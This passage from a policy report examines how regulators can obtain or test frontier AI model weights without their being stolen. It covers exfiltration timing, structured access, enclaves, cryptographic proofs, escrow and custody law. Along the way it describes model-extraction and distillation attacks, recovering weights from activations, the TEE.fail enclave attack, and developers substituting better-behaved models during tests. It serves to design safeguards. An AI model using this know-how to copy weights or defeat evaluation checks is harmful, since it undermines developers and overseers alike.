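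Two cases are too few to estimate a reliable rate, and neither developer had guarded the copies closely. A court-appointed expert who risks contempt is also likely to be more careful than a researcher who clicked through a licence. But these are the only well-known cases of a copy leaking from a recipient, as a compelled copy could, and they suggest that recipients deserve as much attention as hackers.

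### How long a theft would take

A model with a trillion weights fills one terabyte if each weight takes one byte. A connection of one gigabit per second carries 125 megabytes per second, so it would transfer the whole file in 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. At two bytes per weight, the file is twice as large and takes about 4.4 hours, so an intruder could still copy it in one evening after the office closed.

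If a device on the network let only one gigabyte out each day, a one-terabyte file would take 1,000 days to copy out. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a different defence, also meant to slow secret copying from minutes or hours to days or years.

The delay is only useful if somebody notices the theft in the meantime. An intruder who went undetected as long as the one at the OCC, roughly 600 days, would have copied about 60% of the file. A thief could also compress the file before sending it. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) found that compression designed for this purpose can significantly shorten a theft. Halving the file's size would cut the 1,000 days to 500, which is less time than the OCC's intruder had. Limits on network traffic also don't stop someone from carrying a copy out on a drive.

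The experts RAND consulted disagreed heatedly about such limits. Some considered them an extremely useful defence with little effect on legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would seriously disrupt it. The objection about disruption is stronger for a developer than for a regulator, because a popular chatbot sends its users far more than a gigabyte a day, while a copy kept for testing has only a few users. A gigabyte holds about as much plain text as a thousand books, so the limit would rarely hinder those users unless they wanted to export large records of the model's internal activity.

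### What happens when several organisations hold copies

Suppose that six organisations hold copies: a regulator, its laboratory, two outside experts, a court and a partner authority abroad. Each has a 2% chance of having its copy stolen in any year, independently of the others. The chance that all six copies stay safe for a year is 0.98 to the sixth power, or about 89%, so the chance of at least one theft is about 11%.

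The 2% is only an illustration, and no data support it or any other figure, but the calculation shows how the risk grows with the number of holders and with time. A ten-year period is realistic because the EU's rules might let the Commission keep weights for more than a decade. On the same assumptions, the chance of at least one theft over ten years would be 18% with a single holder and 70% with six.

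The holders' risks aren't independent. The attackers who reached the Dutch Data Protection Authority in January 2026 used flaws in Ivanti's software for managing staff phones, and attackers hit the Netherlands' Council for the Judiciary through the same software. If all six holders relied on one product, a single flaw in it could expose every copy.

This sort of connection makes the 11% too high, provided that each holder's own risk stays at 2%. The chance of at least one theft would be 2% if the six always failed together and 12% if no two ever failed in the same year. The true figure must lie between these, so a wrong guess about the 2% could matter much more than a wrong guess about independence.

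One holder's security affects how often thieves attack the others. A thief who fails at the regulator can try its expert, and a sensible thief would start with whoever looks weakest. If one of the six holders had a 10% yearly chance of a theft and the rest stayed at 2%, the yearly chance of at least one theft would rise to about 19%. Improving security at the five stronger holders would then help much less than improving it at the weak one or not giving that holder a copy.

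A judge also needs to know how much risk the demand adds, because the developer might lose the weights anyway. If the developer's own yearly risk were 10%, one extra holder at 2% would raise the total to only 11.8%. An authority could fairly point this out to a developer that can't keep out state hackers. But the developer could reply that the extra copy adds risk from different people, such as criminals who had no chance of breaking into its data centre but might break into an expert's office.

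### Leaked weights and leaked training data

Someone who steals weights avoids the cost of training, which can reach hundreds of millions of dollars, and pays only for running the model. In 2024 RAND put the running cost at less than half a cent for about 750 words.

The harm from a theft depends on who the thief is. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could redistribute the model at scale without its safeguards. An intelligence service would more likely keep the theft secret and use the model itself. It could also study the weights to find inputs that defeat the safeguards on the developer's public service, and the developer wouldn't know to warn anyone.

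Stolen training data can help a rival build a model if it already has the computers and staff to train one, but much of the harm falls on the people whose details or works the data contains. The severity depends on the contents, since a thief gains little from another copy of public web pages but could use private conversations for blackmail. Leaked personal details can also do lasting harm, because people can't change their medical histories the way a developer can eventually replace a stolen model with a better one.

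Part of a dataset is also worth stealing, whereas even half of a model's weights are usually of little use to a thief. Someone who steals 1% of a set of chat logs, for example, can read every conversation in that 1%. A collection of 100 terabytes, like the one Stability AI gave to the artists suing it, would take about nine days to copy over a one-gigabit connection, but a thief could stop early and keep what had arrived. A transfer limit of one gigabyte a day would therefore protect weights far better than users' conversations.

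### Whether the risk justifies secrecy

This risk benefits developers by giving them a respectable reason to refuse scrutiny. Hurel and colleagues, whose project had Google's support, found that developers restrict access because of security concerns, while evaluators lack the information they need to do their work well. Kembery and colleagues warn that too much caution about access could concentrate power over AI and delay safety research. If nobody outside the company can examine a model, a dangerous fault may reach millions of users, and a judge should count that risk against refusing the demand.

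Developers are also less protective of their weights when they can make money. Several sell their models through other companies' cloud services, which means running the weights in those companies' data centres. A developer that does this can't argue that letting the weights leave its own buildings is always unacceptable, though it can say that it chose those companies and can hold them to a contract.

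This is a strong argument for giving investigators supervised access, but a weaker one for giving them a copy. If the developer refuses supervised access too, the argument for a copy is stronger, and the developer's concern is probably not theft.

A regulator might also argue that stolen weights soon lose their value because AI progresses so fast. This is largely true for a commercial rival. Meta's leaked LLaMA was impressive in early 2023, but anyone can now download far better models for free. The argument also fits many investigations, which need the version of the model that was in use during an incident a year or two earlier.

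A model doesn't become less capable as it ages. If it can help someone make a biological weapon in 2026, it will still be able to in 2031, though governments may have found better ways to prevent such attacks by then. A theft becomes less dangerous when other people publish models with the same abilities. A judge could therefore ask whether anyone can already download a model about as capable as the one in dispute. If so, a theft would add little danger for the public, although the developer could still lose its trade secrets.

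## Giving investigators access without giving them a copy

An investigator can avoid most of the risk of theft by testing a model where it is already stored. Researchers call this structured access, which lets outsiders run predefined kinds of tests on a model without receiving a copy. The table compares six ways to do this.

| Arrangement | What the investigator can do | What the developer can see | What can still leak |
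|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated interface with the safeguards off | Send inputs and read the answers | Every input and answer, unless logging is off | The model's abilities, through distillation, and memorised training text |
| White-box tools run remotely | Read activations, fine-tune the model | The tools and every request | The same, plus parts of the weights |
| Work at the developer's premises | Whatever the agreement allows | The visitors, their screens and their machines | Whatever the visitors remember or smuggle out |
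| Tests written on a mock model | Run approved code on the real model | The test code, and sometimes the questions | Whatever the approved results contain |
| Secure enclave | Run secret tests on secret weights | Only what both sides agree to release | The answers, or everything if someone breaks the hardware |
| Cryptographic proof | Check one claim about the model | The test questions | Almost nothing beyond the claim |

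### An interface with the safeguards off

The developer gives the investigators separate accounts connected to a named version of the model. It turns off the filters, or offers a helpful-only version, and exempts the accounts from the monitoring that would normally get an account suspended for repeated questions about nerve agents. The investigators send their tests over the internet and keep the answers.

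Britain's AI Security Institute already tests Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards on a voluntary basis, according to its *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. In September 2025 Anthropic said it had given the institute and its American counterpart access to several versions of Anthropic's systems, from unprotected to fully protected. It had also shown them the scores its filters gave each request. A tester who sees those scores can tell how close a request came to being blocked and adjust the next one, which is much faster than guessing from refusals.

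Letting investigators use the model through accounts that the developer controls is cheap and probably the best starting point for most investigations. The main danger is that someone could steal a login and use a model that refuses no requests. The developer can limit the accounts to named people, require a physical security key and set an expiry date. It can also cut off access within seconds, which it couldn't do if investigators had a copy.

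### What the answers give away

A model's answers can reveal some of its weights. At its last step, a language model multiplies a list of internal numbers by a fixed table of weights to score every possible next word. The vocabulary is much larger than the list, so the scores follow a pattern across prompts, and someone who collects enough of them can work out the table. In 2024, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered this table from two small OpenAI models for under $20 and estimated that recovering it from GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost under $2,000. The table is only one layer, so nobody could run the model with it alone. OpenAI later restricted the features that made the attack cheap.

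Distillation takes more answers but gives the thief something useful. In 2023 a Stanford team bought 52,000 answers from an OpenAI model for under $500 and used them to train a small Meta model, which then followed instructions much as the OpenAI model did. Commercial efforts are far larger. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

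A model's answers can also contain training text, as the $200 attack on ChatGPT showed. In January 2026, Stanford researchers reported extracting nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a copyright or privacy case, this text is the evidence the investigator wants, so a filter that blocks it would defeat the purpose of the test.

A developer might respond by limiting the number of queries, but the investigator could then miss a lot of evidence. If a fault appears once in 10,000 answers, an investigator needs about 30,000 queries for a 95% chance of seeing it. With a limit of 1,000 queries, the chance falls below 10%. A limit of 30,000 would be enough for that investigation, but it would also let the investigator collect more than half as many answers as the Stanford team used.

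It would be better to limit what the investigator takes away. The answers could stay on the developer's server, where the investigator's program scores them and the investigator can read any of them on screen. Only the scores and the answers needed as evidence would leave. The developer could also supply the probabilities of particular answers instead of probabilities for the whole vocabulary. This would make recovering the model's last layer slower and more expensive but still let the investigator measure rare behaviour.

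### White-box tools run remotely

For a white-box test, the investigator writes a short program. It might run a set of prompts, record the activations at one layer, train a lie detector on those activations and return the detector's accuracy. The developer runs the program on a server that holds the weights and sends back the result. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a publicly funded American research service, already works like this for open-weight models, so the idea is practical. A developer would still have to adapt such tools to its own software.

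Raw activations are riskier than finished results. Suppose a layer multiplies 10,000 incoming numbers by a table of 100 million weights to produce 10,000 outgoing ones. Anyone who sees both sets of numbers for 10,000 suitable inputs has enough equations to solve for every weight in the table. At two bytes per number, both sets total about 400 megabytes, which would fit within a transfer limit of one gigabyte a day.

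The same limit protects the full model much better, because copying the file could take years. But it hardly affects distillation, since the Stanford team's 52,000 answers came to only about 20 megabytes.

The developer will want to read the investigator's program before running it, in case the program copies weights into its results, but reading it reveals what the investigator is looking for. A strict limit on the size of the results reduces the need for this review, since a one-kilobyte result can't contain more than a kilobyte of weights.

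### Visits and remote viewing

Investigators can also go to the developer, as lawyers do when they inspect training data in a secure room. Microsoft has let governments review its source code since 2003, and in 2014 it opened the first of several "transparency centres", where officials can examine the code but not take it away. It set up the programme to reassure customers that its products had no back doors. The centres show that controlled inspection can work, but because Microsoft chooses the terms, they don't show that a company under investigation would cooperate.

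The centre that examined Huawei's equipment in Britain was more demanding. It opened in Banbury in 2010, and Huawei paid for it and employed its staff, who held British security clearances. From 2014 a board chaired by a senior British cybersecurity official oversaw its work. The staff studied Huawei's products for years and found serious faults despite being on its payroll, and the board described these faults in public reports.

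But the centre couldn't confirm that the source code it examined was the code running in British telephone networks, because its staff couldn't reliably compile it into the same program Huawei had supplied. It is easier to check that model weights match those in use, because weights don't need to be compiled and identical files have the same hash.

Under the *Online Safety Act 2023*, Ofcom can require an online service to let an authorised person "view remotely" how its algorithms work and what a test produces, in real time. Ofcom's February 2025 *Online safety information gathering guidance* envisages an ordinary screen-sharing call in which the company's own employees run the test and Ofcom can't control the system. Ofcom can use this power against a company with no premises in Britain, but it expects to reserve it for more serious or complex cases.

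The method exposes very little, because Ofcom sees a shared screen and usually gets only totals or averages. It also leaves the company in control. The company gets at least seven days' notice, and if Ofcom supplies the test data, Ofcom will probably send them in advance. Ofcom may password-protect the data, so it could withhold the password until the test begins. Even then, Ofcom can't verify from a shared screen which model produced the answers.

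### Tests written on a mock model

An investigator who can't see a system can still write a test for it if the developer supplies a mock version. The mock accepts the same inputs and returns results in the same form, but its contents are invented. The investigator uses the mock to get the test code working. Both sides then approve the code, which runs once on the real model.

In 2024 staff from Anthropic and Britain's AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, tried this with OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe the trial in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's secret model, and five rows of a public biology dataset for the institute's secret tests. A researcher wrote the test using mock versions of both, and the two sides reviewed it and signed their approval. A shared log recorded each step.

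With everyone on the same call, the whole process took 28 minutes, but moving the files and running the test took only 71 seconds of that. This is quick for one test, but a hundred rounds would take almost 47 hours, which is slow for an investigation where each question depends on the previous answer. The two sides could save time by approving a type of test once and letting the investigator change the questions freely.

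A mock also can't show how the real model behaves, so an investigator may not discover that a test was badly designed until after running it on the real model. For a language model, an open-weight model with the same interface is better for practice, because it gives real answers and the investigator can experiment on it without asking permission.

### Secure enclaves

The 2024 test ran in a secure enclave, a hardware-protected part of a computer designed to keep the machine's operator from reading its contents. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory with temporary keys and signs a hash of the software running there. This signed statement is called an attestation.

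Both sides compare the attestation with the software they agreed to use. If it matches, the developer sends the weights and the investigator sends the tests, each through an encrypted connection. The software runs the tests and releases the agreed results, and then the enclave shuts down. Whoever set up the enclave can switch it off early but can't look inside.

In August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google had used this method on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights really were secret. AVERI, an AI auditing non-profit, tested the model with unpublished questions from the industry group MLCommons, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested it with its own secret prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for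 first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither tester could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the answers.

This is the best evidence so far that a government institute can run secret tests on a company's secret model. But *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) also records some large gaps. The method works best if the testers can check all the software in the enclave. A developer can keep parts of its code hidden if the enclave restricts those parts to a list of harmless operations that can't send data out. Rewriting Gemini's code to meet this condition would have taken too much engineering, so some of it ran in the enclave unchecked, which AVERI knew and accepted.

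Google also ran the cloud service that hosted the enclave, and its services signed and verified the attestation. Enclaves are meant to protect users unless the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer collude, but here the cloud provider was the company under test. That may be acceptable in a voluntary trial. A regulator that suspects a developer of cheating should use another company's data centre and check the attestation independently.

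The enclave had a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A two-terabyte model would need at least 25 such chips, with encrypted links between them. Trask and colleagues plan to try larger clusters next, but they warned after the 2024 trial that the timing of messages between chips could reveal secrets about a model. Larger clusters will therefore need new security research as well as more hardware.

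Speed shouldn't be a serious obstacle, since both reports put the slowdown from using an enclave on these chips at under 5%. Most of the effort went into legal agreements and reviewing code. The enclave doesn't prevent distillation if the answers leave it, and AVERI's staff received the answers to judge them.

Someone with physical access to the machine may be able to defeat the hardware's protections. In October 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a small device placed between a memory chip and its slot. The equipment costs under $1,000. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that the attack takes three minutes and works against the latest protections from all three main chipmakers, although the attacker must also take over the machine's operating system. The researchers extracted the keys that sign attestations, so they could make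 an unprotected machine look like a genuine enclave.

The risk therefore depends on who controls the building that houses the enclave. A developer that hosted it could use such an attack to read the tests or fake the result. If the enclave were in the regulator's offices, a dishonest official could use the same attack to take the weights. A guarded data centre belonging to neither side would be safer for both.

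### Proofs about a model

Cryptography can sometimes replace access altogether. A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that a statement about its model is true without revealing the weights. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, designed one for a model's score on a test:

1. The auditor chooses what to measure, such as how well the model predicts a set of texts.
2. The developer sends a commitment, a kind of cryptographic fingerprint that fixes the weights without revealing them.
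3. The auditor chooses the texts.
4. The developer runs the committed model on them and sends the score with a proof.
5. The auditor checks the proof.

This order prevents the developer from changing the model after seeing the texts. For a 512-token text (a few hundred words), producing the proof takes 41 to 59 seconds with models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds with one of 13 billion. Checking it takes less than half a second. These times are sums of separate measurements of the main operations, rather than timings of a complete proof.

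A thousand texts would take about 36 hours with the 13-billion-parameter model on one chip, which is practical. But frontier models are much larger, and the auditor has to know the model's design, which most leading developers keep secret. Liang and colleagues also convert the weights to whole numbers, so the score may differ slightly from the original model's. The method measures how a model scores a given text, whereas an investigator usually wants to see what the model writes.

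Proofs that a particular model produced a given answer are also slow. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that a full proof for one run of Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, takes 388 seconds. The paper proposes recording the whole computation and checking a random sample of it, which takes milliseconds. A single sample can miss cheating, so the auditor must repeat the check.

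### Proofs about training data

Proofs about training take far more computation if they cover every calculation. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit, in which the developer commits to its data and weights and proves that the data produced the weights. Auditors can later ask questions about either and get answers with proofs. But ZkAudit needs 328 seconds for each training step of an image model with 3.5 million parameters, according to figures collected by Liang and colleagues. Training a frontier model takes many steps, each requiring far more computation.

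*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a method that needs less computation. While the model trains, a program records a compact fingerprint of the weights and data at each step and reruns a random sample of steps to check that the developer trained the model as declared. This slowed the training of a model with 2 billion parameters by at most 19%. The practical version is secure only if the developer cannot tamper with a disguised program running on its own machines, and a well-funded company might be able to do so.

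This method suits a law covering future models better than an investigation of existing models, because recording has to start when training does. The checker also still needs access to the final weights, and to the training data if it has to confirm that something was left out of training. The checker could do this work on the developer's premises or in an enclave.

Cryptographic checks also look for exact matches. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) points out that a small change in wording gives a text a completely different hash. A developer could therefore truthfully prove that it never trained on a newspaper's original article, even if it had trained on a copy with a few words changed. Statistical tests on the finished model can't reliably show whether a particular record was in the training data either, according to *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025). For a model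 that already exists, a supervised search of the data is still better evidence.

### Checking that the tested model is the deployed one

A developer could pass any of these tests by supplying a better-behaved model than the one its customers use. This can happen without fraud. In April 2025, the version of Llama 4 that Meta entered in a popular public chatbot ranking turned out to be tuned for conversation and different from the one it had released.

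The simplest protection is to make the developer file the hash of the deployed weights before it learns anything about the test. A dishonest developer could still file the right hash and run a different file, so the regulator must be able to trust whatever calculates the hash of the weights being tested. In an enclave, the attested software can calculate that hash from the weights it receives.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues extend this to ordinary use in *Attestable Audits* (2025). Their enclave publishes the test result in a public log, along with hashes of the model and the test. When the developer later serves customers from another enclave, that enclave runs only if its weights match the published hash. Each customer can then verify that the answers come from the tested model.

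The prototype ran on ordinary processors instead of AI chips and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (about 75,000 words), compared with $0.12 on a graphics chip without an enclave. It also needed a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 51% on a standard knowledge test, while the uncompressed model scored 59%. A regulator should therefore ask whether the developer compressed the model for the test. The 2026 trials avoided most of the extra cost by using AI chips with built-in enclaves, but a developer would still have to move its whole service into enclaves to give customers this guarantee.

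A regulator without special hardware can send the same harmless prompts many times to the test interface and to an ordinary customer account, then check whether the two sets of answers differ by more than chance would explain. In 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin used a test like this on companies that sold access to Meta's open-weight models and found that 11 of 31 services gave answers that didn't match those from the weights Meta had published. The method is cheap and hard for the developer to detect, but it could miss a change that affects only a few dangerous subjects.

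If the developer trained a helpful-only model differently from the deployed model, their weights differ, so their hashes can't match. The regulator could ask for records of how the developer made the helpful-only model, or it could remove the refusals itself by fine-tuning the deployed model on the developer's servers. Fine-tuning takes longer, but the regulator can then trace the model it tests back to the one customers use.

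### Keeping the tests secret

A developer that can read the questions may also prepare the model for them. This can happen by accident if logged questions end up in the next round of training. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found strong evidence that test questions had leaked into the training data of roughly half of the 31 models it examined.

Fixing the model's hash before sending the questions prevents the developer from preparing for the current test, but the developer still learns the questions for next time. The regulator can write new questions for each test, but this is expensive for subjects such as biological weapons, where few people are qualified to write them. Running the test in an enclave lets the regulator reuse questions because the developer doesn't see them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes hardware that would confirm which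 model was running while hiding the test from the developer. The hardware would make it harder to train a model to perform badly, or behave safely, only on the test questions.

### Access records when the developer's logs are off

Without an enclave, the European Commission can protect its questions by ordering the developer to disable its logging. The draft regulation would have let the Commission order developers to "disable and remove" logging measures, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. The Commission dropped "and remove" from the final regulation, so a developer can leave its logging software installed and switch it back on after the test.

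The developer could still keep a simple record of connections and transfers, since the size of a transfer rarely reveals what someone asked. A third party that both sides accept, such as a security firm, could keep the full record of questions and answers. The system would encrypt each entry so that reading it required two keys, one held by the developer and one by the Commission. Each entry would also include a hash of the previous one, and the system would regularly send the latest hash to both sides. If anyone later changed an entry, the hashes would no longer match. Liu and Sharma protect their training records with a similar chain.

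The Commission's power covers logging by the developer, so an order to disable logging wouldn't obviously prevent a third party from keeping this record. The two sides should still agree to this arrangement in writing before the test, including who can ask to open the record and who decides if they disagree. If the tests contain classified material, the third party would also need security clearance.

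If the developer's record showed that 300 gigabytes had left its servers over a weekend, when the test should have produced a few hundred megabytes, the developer could cut the connection at once and ask to open the full record for those two days. The Commission could also use the record to check what the evaluators had received if the model leaked a year later and the developer blamed them.

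## Keeping a copy safe when one must be handed over

Supervised access works only while the developer keeps the right model, runs it honestly and stays in business. If a developer has already swapped in a better-behaved model during a test, another test on its servers would be unreliable. A bankrupt developer may stop paying for its cloud servers, and the provider may then wipe them. Even an honest developer may delete an old model years before a lawsuit about it reaches trial.

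In some of these cases, officials don't need to run the model. If the developer is bankrupt or the trial is years away, the file only needs to be kept unaltered. An authority needs a working copy only if no enclave in a neutral data centre can hold the model, and the authority either can't trust the developer to run the tests or can't let the developer see them.

### Preserving a sealed copy

The mildest step is to order the developer to keep the weights file and give the authority its hash. The order should also cover the settings, the standing instructions and the software that loads the weights.

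American courts can punish a party that loses electronic evidence by failing to take reasonable steps to keep it. If the party meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence, the judge can tell the jury to presume the evidence was unfavourable, or decide the case against that party. Regulators often have weaker powers. The AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect the investigation of a serious incident, but it has no similar rule for general-purpose models.

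If the developer might destroy the file or go out of business, an escrow agent can hold it instead. Software companies have long deposited source code with such agents so customers can get it if the supplier fails. For weights, the developer should encrypt the file first so the agent can't read it.

If only the developer holds the decryption key, a hostile or bankrupt developer can make the deposit worthless. If the escrow agent holds it too, the agent has a working copy of the model. Shamir's secret sharing avoids both problems. It treats the key as a number and uses a random line that crosses the vertical axis at that number. The developer, the court and the escrow agent each get a different point on the line. Any two of them can redraw the line and find the key, but one alone cannot, because a line through a single point could cross the axis anywhere. Real systems do this with a finite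 set of whole numbers. The court and the agent can therefore open the file if the developer refuses to help, and the key can still be recovered if one point is lost.

The most likely failure is that somebody seals the wrong file. The agent can check that the encrypted file hasn't changed, but this doesn't prove that it contains the deployed model. Before the file is sealed, a neutral expert should load it on the developer's machines and compare its answers with those of the public service. Drives also decay, so the agent should keep copies on two drives and recalculate their hashes every few months.

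### The decision and the choice of holder

If a sealed copy isn't enough, the authority should write down why before it asks for a working one. The decision should name the tests, explain why each wouldn't work on the developer's servers or in an enclave, and set a date for destroying the copy. Repeating the law's wording isn't enough, because it doesn't tell the developer which test needs the copy.

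The authority then has to choose who will hold the file.

| Holder | Main advantage | Main weakness | Most suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| The regulator | It answers directly to the courts for its decision | It rarely has the hardware or the security | Documents and small data samples |
| A national laboratory | Guards, cleared staff and isolated supercomputers | It may want the model for its own work | Running a frontier model, especially in classified tests |
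| A government AI institute | Its staff know how to test models | It often relies on developers' goodwill, which a forced copy could damage | Designing and running tests in someone else's building |
| A court-appointed expert | Neutral, and the court can punish misconduct | Seldom has a secure building | Examining the model where another body stores it |
| A commercial escrow agent | Neutral and used to long-term storage | It usually can't run the model | Sealed copies |

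For a frontier model, the best arrangement is probably for a national laboratory to hold the copy and for an AI institute or court expert to test it. That way, the people who want answers from the model don't control the copy.

In May 2025, OpenAI brought the weights of o3, a leading model, to Los Alamos National Laboratory in locked metal briefcases with armed security, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. The laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, installed them on Venado, a supercomputer with no connection to the wider internet. That August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that o3 was running on a classified network.

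The transfer shows that a government can receive and run a frontier model without putting it online. But OpenAI took part willingly, so the case doesn't show how a laboratory would treat a developer that objected. Scientists at first used o3 for many kinds of research, and after it moved to the secure network they could use it for weapons work. Staff at two other nuclear laboratories use it too. The official in charge of the computers told Vox he was surprised by how fast people became dependent on it. Staff who held a compelled copy would also be tempted to use it for other purposes, so the order must forbid any use except the named tests.

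### Moving and guarding the file

Before the transfer, outside specialists should try to steal a dummy file of the same size from the room where the weights will go. This test is needed because a holder can have excellent written policies and still fail it. The developer should see the result but not judge it, because a developer could raise endless security objections to avoid the order. Under the European Commission's 2026 regulation, a developer that needs more time can ask for it, giving reasons, before the deadline expires.

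The developer then encrypts the weights and sends them on a drive by guarded courier. The key shares travel separately, so a thief who takes the drive gets nothing usable. Once the drive arrives, representatives of both sides decrypt the file inside the secure room and compare its hash with the one on record. A mismatch means the file is damaged or the wrong one.

A hostile developer could also hide malicious code in the delivery, since some common model file formats can run programs when opened. The order should require a format that stores only numbers. Under the EU regulation, the Commission treats a digital submission as not received if it is "inoperable or unusable", which could include an encrypted file without its key. If the Commission wants weights in this form, its decision should confirm that delivering the encrypted file meets the deadline.

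The computers that run the model should be connected only to each other. Results should leave only on write-once discs, after a second person has inspected them. Repairs are a common weak point, because a technician may plug in a laptop or take a faulty drive back to the manufacturer. Broken seals, or a drive serial number that doesn't match the inventory, would reveal this. The holder should destroy faulty drives on site and accept the loss of the warranty.

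Two vetted people should be present whenever anyone opens the room or handles the weights. Over time, people tend to let one person work alone while the other signs the form later. The door records would then have only one badge entry for a session with two signatures. Changing the pairs regularly makes it harder for two people to agree to break the rules.

The machine should send its activity log to a recorder that the custodians can't alter. The log won't stop thefts if nobody reads it. The security officer can test whether anyone does by occasionally attempting a forbidden transfer and timing how long it takes someone to ask about it.

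If the holder suspects a leak, it should tell the developer within a fixed period, such as 24 hours, even if it isn't sure. Officials may prefer to wait until they know what happened, and the owner may find out first. The day after approving Jerome Stevens's thyroid medicine in August 2000, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) posted the small drug company's manufacturing secrets on its website, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Jerome Stevens Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. Food & Drug Administration* (2005). The company discovered this itself in December, and the FDA took another 36 days to remove everything.

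### Destroying every copy

An investigation may leave behind more copies of the weights than anyone intended. The computer running the model may have saved them to its own disks. If the testers fine-tuned the model to remove its refusals, they created a new version that is more dangerous than the original. The holder therefore needs to keep an inventory of every drive and every altered version, starting on the first day.

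Destroying all the key shares makes the encrypted copies unreadable, and shredding the drives destroys any data that was ever stored on them unencrypted. A representative of the developer should watch the destruction and check each drive's serial number against the inventory. Any missing drive has to be found. These steps can't prove that nobody made an unrecorded copy, but the logs and the two-person rule make one less likely.

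Under 15 U.S.C. § 57b–2, a company can ask the FTC to return its material after a case, but not the copies that the FTC's custodian made for official use. A developer that surrendered model weights under a civil investigative demand could therefore get its drive back while the FTC kept a copy of the weights. The developer should ask for a written agreement on destroying copies before it delivers anything.

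The same section includes some safeguards. The FTC must name a custodian who takes physical possession of the material and is responsible for its use and return. If the custodian leaves, the FTC must appoint a successor and tell the company who that is. Inspection and copying take place at the company's main place of business unless the two sides agree otherwise or a court orders otherwise, so the FTC could begin by examining weights there.

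### What officials may do with the material

A federal employee who deliberately leaks weights could go to prison under the U.S. *Trade Secrets Act*, which also binds CFTC staff. The Act covers federal officers and employees and a few other groups, but doesn't mention contractors in general. A private company runs Los Alamos for the government, so the Act may not cover most of the people who would guard the weights there. The authority should bind them to confidentiality by contract.

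The Act also does little about carelessness. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant disclosed the information and knew that disclosing it was forbidden, according to the Justice Department's *Protection Of Government Property*, so leaving a drive on a train wouldn't normally be an offense. Prosecutions are rare. TRAC, which tracks federal cases, listed two for the 2026 fiscal year on its page for the U.S. Code's *Disclosure of confidential information generally*.

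Members of the public can request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act, but Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In 2019 the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. The Court didn't decide whether the assurance is required, and the Justice Department's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* advises agencies to consider both conditions. A developer should therefore get a written promise of confidentiality before handing over a copy.

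To withhold a record, an agency must also reasonably foresee that disclosure would cause harm, as Ropes & Gray's *Protecting Trade Secrets in FDA Submissions from FOIA Disclosure* (2025) explains. That harm should be easy to show for the weights of a closed model. Exemptions usually allow an agency to withhold a record but don't require it to. However, the Trade Secrets Act covers at least everything that Exemption 4 does, according to the Justice Department's *FOIA Guide, 2004 Edition* (2004), so an agency generally can't release material covered by Exemption 4 unless another law authorises it.

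All material the FTC compels while investigating a possible violation is exempt by statute from public records requests, so the FTC doesn't need Exemption 4 to withhold it. Material from its broader studies has weaker protection. The company must mark that material confidential, and if the FTC disagrees, the agency must give the company at least ten days' notice before publishing it. During that time, the company can ask a court to block publication.

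Weights handed to the FTC are more likely to reach other agencies than the public. The FTC can give federal law enforcement agencies copies of documents, but it can only let them inspect "tangible things". If weights on a drive count as a document, copies could spread to several agencies. The developer should ask the FTC to treat the drive as a tangible thing.

Congress can ask for the material too. The FTC's secrecy rules don't prevent disclosure to either house or its committees, but the FTC must immediately notify the owner if Congress requests anything marked confidential. The U.S. Code has a similar exception for evidence that the Justice Department gets through antitrust demands. Members of Congress have constitutional immunity for what they reveal in official debates. A committee can learn what it needs from a briefing or a demonstration, and the developer should offer one as soon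 as it gets the FTC's notice.

An intelligence service that wanted to use the model couldn't rely on the FTC's power to share evidence, which is only for law enforcement, but it might have another legal power, perhaps a secret one. Splitting the key gives the developer some practical protection, because a holder who needs a second party to open the file can't pass on a readable copy alone. This protection disappears while the model is running, which is another reason to keep the tests short.

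EU treaties require officials to keep professional secrets even after they leave their jobs. Public access rules also let the Commission refuse to release documents if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest. But Article 78 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have an agreement guaranteeing adequate confidentiality. The article also preserves duties to provide information under national criminal law, so a prosecutor might be able to demand the copy from whoever holds it.

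The same article has a stricter rule for some government secrets. If a police, immigration or asylum authority develops a high-risk AI system, the system's technical documentation must stay on the authority's premises, and only regulators' staff with the right security clearance may see it or a copy of it. EU lawmakers did not extend this protection to companies' weights, which would do far more damage if they leaked. The Commission could apply the same rule to weights in its own decisions.

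### Who pays if the copy leaks

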